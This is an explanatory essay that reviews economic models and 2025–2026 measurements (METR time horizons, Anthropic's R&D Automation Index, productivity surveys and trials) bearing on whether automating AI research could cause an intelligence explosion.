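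### Feedback across several kinds of research

The economists Trammell and Korinek found in their review of growth models that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not produce it alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues examine how research in one industry can help research in others.

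Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.6% and chip progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up further chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. If each field benefited only from its own improvements, its growth would slow down, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is more than the original improvement, so growth in both accelerates.

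Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind for any number of industries. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they assume that software research is fully automated and other industries are 5% automated. The model economy then reaches a singularity within six years.

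The 5% is a modest assumption, but full automation of software research again requires AI that can do a worker's whole job, in the industry that matters most at the start. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. As in the comparison of Davidson's earlier work with Jones and Tonetti's, the conclusion depends on how quickly AI learns to do the tasks it can't yet do.

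### Do experiments limit AI research?

Even an AI that could do every task would need computing power to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for several Chinese companies are similar.

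Companies run many experiments, which is evidence that experiments are valuable, but not that more labor would be useless without them. Companies may run so many because computing power is cheap compared with their best researchers' time. With more labor, they might plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, σ, from what companies had bought. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare computing power per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. If companies bought much more computing power per employee as it got cheaper, computing power and labor would appear to be good substitutes. With this method, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

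They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Computing got much cheaper over the period, but models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with labor. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

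Neither number is very reliable. The employee counts include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if this fraction changed much over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of that calculation, which helps explain why the data seem to fit it so well.

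The disagreement is partly about how better software affects experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for algorithms, has found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Because both inputs double, research doubles whatever the elasticity is, and the feedback equation again produces an explosion.

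This reply fails if the experiments have to keep up with the most advanced models. Better algorithms then improve the largest model as well as the experiments, so the number of experiments a company can run near that level stays the same. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu show that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, which would require AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

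Past innovations suggest this would be difficult. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from innovations that help more at larger scale, and small experiments can easily miss or underestimate those. But human researchers made these discoveries while their computing power was growing rapidly, so they had little reason to find out how much they could learn without that growth.

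A bottleneck can also rule out endless acceleration and still allow a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 between computing power and labor, which makes them complements. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast, enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI's statement of the opposing argument, in which Epoch AI acknowledges that it knew of no good estimate of how complementary experiments and insight are.

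Research might also be hard to divide among so many workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes standard growth models for assuming that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers may not find a million useful things to do at once. The article still concludes that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. Its objection applies fully to emulations, particularly to Shulman's scenario of a million copies working on the same problem.

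### Experiments on research itself

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize. They think new experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. Historical data can't easily separate the effects of labor and computing power, because AI companies increased both very quickly at the same time.

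Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest several ways to separate them. An AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but the company could reduce the expense by varying AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

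The survey would be a useful start, but doubling one input may be too small a change to settle much. With equal weights, twice the labor produces 1.33 times as much research if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 times as much if σ is 2.58. Few managers could tell these cases apart, though only the first implies a strict limit. With ten times the labor, the multiples are 1.8 and 4.6, so an experiment that varied AI labor over a wide range would be much more informative. It would have to run long enough to include the slow work of testing ideas on large models, since a team with extra labor can always make quick progress on the easiest problems.

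Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to assess the feedback loop without knowing the production function. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their data, algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They assume that a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current figure at 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it has been rising. This approach doesn't require AI that can do all of a researcher's tasks, because it counts whatever AI adds to research.

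## What measurements of AI research can replace

Nobody could observe a machine researcher in 2008, so Hanson and Shulman based their reasoning on people. In their scenario, an emulated engineer would be able to do whatever the scanned engineer could do, cost as much as the hardware she ran on, and work as fast as that hardware allowed. AI systems now do research at several companies, and testers can observe at least part of what these systems can do, what they cost and how much they speed up the work.

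### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of what AI can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR hired programmers and timed them to get these lengths. One of the harder tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of around three hours.

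A system that fails half the time is a poor substitute for a colleague. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the model's METR time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, so it was less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon suggests. An emulation of a competent programmer would probably fail at fewer than one in five half-hour jobs. However, Tadepalli notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled equally fast, so the trend doesn't depend on which success rate METR uses.

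METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the best systems. In the spring of 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites this result. Converting a time horizon into a share of research is also hard. Tadepalli puts the share of remaining work automated with each doubling of the horizon at 60%, but it could be as low as 30% or as high as 73%, depending on how research time is spread over short and long tasks.

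### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has tried to measure that share directly with its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026. The company sorted its work on new models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" is level 4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, where level 3 means that Claude does large pieces under close direction. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area.

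The ratings were based on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Such records may omit time people spent fixing agents' mistakes, and a model may overrate work by models like itself. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check for these problems, and Tadepalli could not use the index in his model.

Even an accurate share would not be enough to work out how much faster research could go. Suppose AI could do 26% of research tasks with no human help, and that its labor were free and unlimited. In Tadepalli's model, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if nothing could make up for a shortage of the remaining tasks. It would go 2.2 times as fast at his preferred elasticity of substitution, and 5.9 times as fast at the top of his range. These figures leave out the human supervision of tasks that Claude leads,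 which lowers the speedup, and Claude's help with most of the other tasks, which raises it.

Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. In Shulman's equation, 30,000 emulated engineers would count as 30,000 researchers, but no such conversion exists for agents that need supervision and can do only some tasks. Epoch AI has made a first list of AI research tasks, in six categories, partly because analysts otherwise tend to extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure.

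On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself.

Open-ended research is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both the AI's research judgment and its execution. Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. They also cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas, but research also requires carrying out the ideas.

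Some evidence suggests that AI's judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But making one good decision is easier than directing a project for several weeks.

### How much faster people work with AI

Controlled trials avoid the problem of rating tasks by comparing how long people take with and without AI. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

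METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. This excluded the people most likely to benefit, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time tasks properly when developers ran several agents at once. In its progress report for that month, METR (2026) adds that developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much.

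Surveys are easier to run but depend on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) found that technical workers estimated AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They recalled that it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time programmers in the trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to discount the later estimates as well. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents.

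Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In the spring of 2026, they estimated a fourfold increase in productivity with Claude Mythos Preview. By the autumn, staff using the company's best internal model estimated an increase of about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The later figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews.

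Counts of code don't rely on anyone's memory. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase would mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is 1, their output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8. Every model METR tried gave a factor above 2. These models assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may simply write longer programs.

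### What machine research costs

In Hanson's scenario, the key date was when a machine worker became cheaper than a person. METR has made that comparison for one narrow kind of research, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder reports that this comes to roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR calls the figure very uncertain.

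METR then set six AI models to work on the same problem with budgets of up to $10,000, which would buy about a 4% gain at the human price. The models made only small contributions. They started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times. This matters a great deal in the model from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot is very useful at first but nearly useless once the low branches are bare. The price of AI research therefore depends on how many easy improvements remain. An emulated engineer could make the same improvements as the person she was copied from, so Hanson needed only to compare her running cost with a wage.

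Companies are buying more machine labor. A chart from OpenAI's September report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that daily spending on AI by the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $600 would pay for four hours of a person's time. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but the chart measures researchers' use of AI, which can rise much faster than how much they discover.

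### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

A company's AI may improve much more slowly than its staff's productivity suggests, since experiments and training still take time and computing power. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, the company estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times as large to double overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would be enough. It thought the AI Futures Model would put the figure at around eight. That model, from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will automate AI research. METR has published a simpler version by Thomas Kwa with eight parameters.

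The last column of the table shows the weight labor would need in the production function for each estimate to be right, if the elasticity between labor and computing power were 1.

| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Implied weight of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40-fold | 0.19 |
| AI Futures Model, as Redwood Research reads it | about 8-fold | 0.33 |
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold | 0.43 |

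The same twelvefold gain in staff productivity would make progress 1.6 times as fast with the lowest of these weights and 2.9 times as fast with the highest. Nobody has measured the weight directly, so the better check is how fast the models have improved.

Until recently that evidence was thin. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be the start of an acceleration, but that it was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. That month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat.

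METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, Todd's main alternative explanation, was not the cause. Naam may still be right about OpenAI, since METR studied only Anthropic.

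The estimate relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the trend. He also notes that Anthropic's recent estimates had been lower, at 1.5 or more and then about 1.7. METR's view of what caused the acceleration is partly a judgment based on interviews, and outsiders can't examine all the evidence for it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

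If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software must have improved much faster than before. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Suppose both figures applied to Anthropic before the change, and that index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year, or five doublings a year instead of 1.6. This is a rough inference from industry averages, and "efficiency" here includes gains from better training data.

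A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Better tools could raise the growth rate only once. In the feedback equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, k would rise while r stayed at or below 1. METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time, which is some evidence against a one-time increase, but one year of data covers only a few generations of models.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

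In September, before METR's investigation of Anthropic was public, Cunningham and colleagues published an estimate that research productivity rises 9% per index point, below the 15% needed. They based it on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no help at the start of that period and, based on the survey of Anthropic's staff, a fourfold gain by the end. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

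They thought even the fourfold gain was probably exaggerated, so they concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough. But that conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the published estimates they list differ widely. The table changes only their assumption about that rate.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
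|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | initial training, at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | initial training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% they calculated would already be enough. But they assume that research effort has tripled each year, and it may have grown much faster recently. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 22%.

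In newer reports, Anthropic's staff put the gain from the best internal model at twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5. If productivity rises 15% with each point, it doubles in about five points, so the newer gain would also pass the threshold and change the result if the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. But these are still self-reports, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because research also needs computing power.

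In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, two members of the team, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft" (METR, 2026). They thought the least certain step was estimating how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They also did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

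### What takeoff models still lack

The measurements are best at showing which tasks AI completes and how much of a laboratory's work it takes part in. Takeoff models also need the returns to research effort, ρ, which depend on how much research produced a given improvement. If efficiency at Anthropic did grow 30-fold in a year while research effort grew tenfold, the usual ratio would put ρ at about 1.5. If effort grew 100-fold, ρ would be about 0.7 and the feedback loop would fade. The ratio is strictly valid only when efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily, which would no longer be true if AI had just changed how fast they grow.

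Efficiency is the more valuable of the two numbers to measure precisely. In Tadepalli's simulations, no intelligence explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Companies could supply much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of recent models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. The researchers found no public data on how much companies spend running agents.

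The elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is no better known. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which gives some support to predictions of a fast takeoff. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and its computing power was growing throughout the period. The models describe what would happen if AI labor kept multiplying while computing power stayed fixed, and no company has had a reason to try that.

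METR's report contains a hint about generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop. It lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so new models arrived every month or two. The generation time could still be much longer, because a company can train several models in parallel, and a model that finishes in September may have been developed without any help from one that finished in July. To measure generation time, Anthropic would have to record when each model began contributing to research and which later model first used the results.
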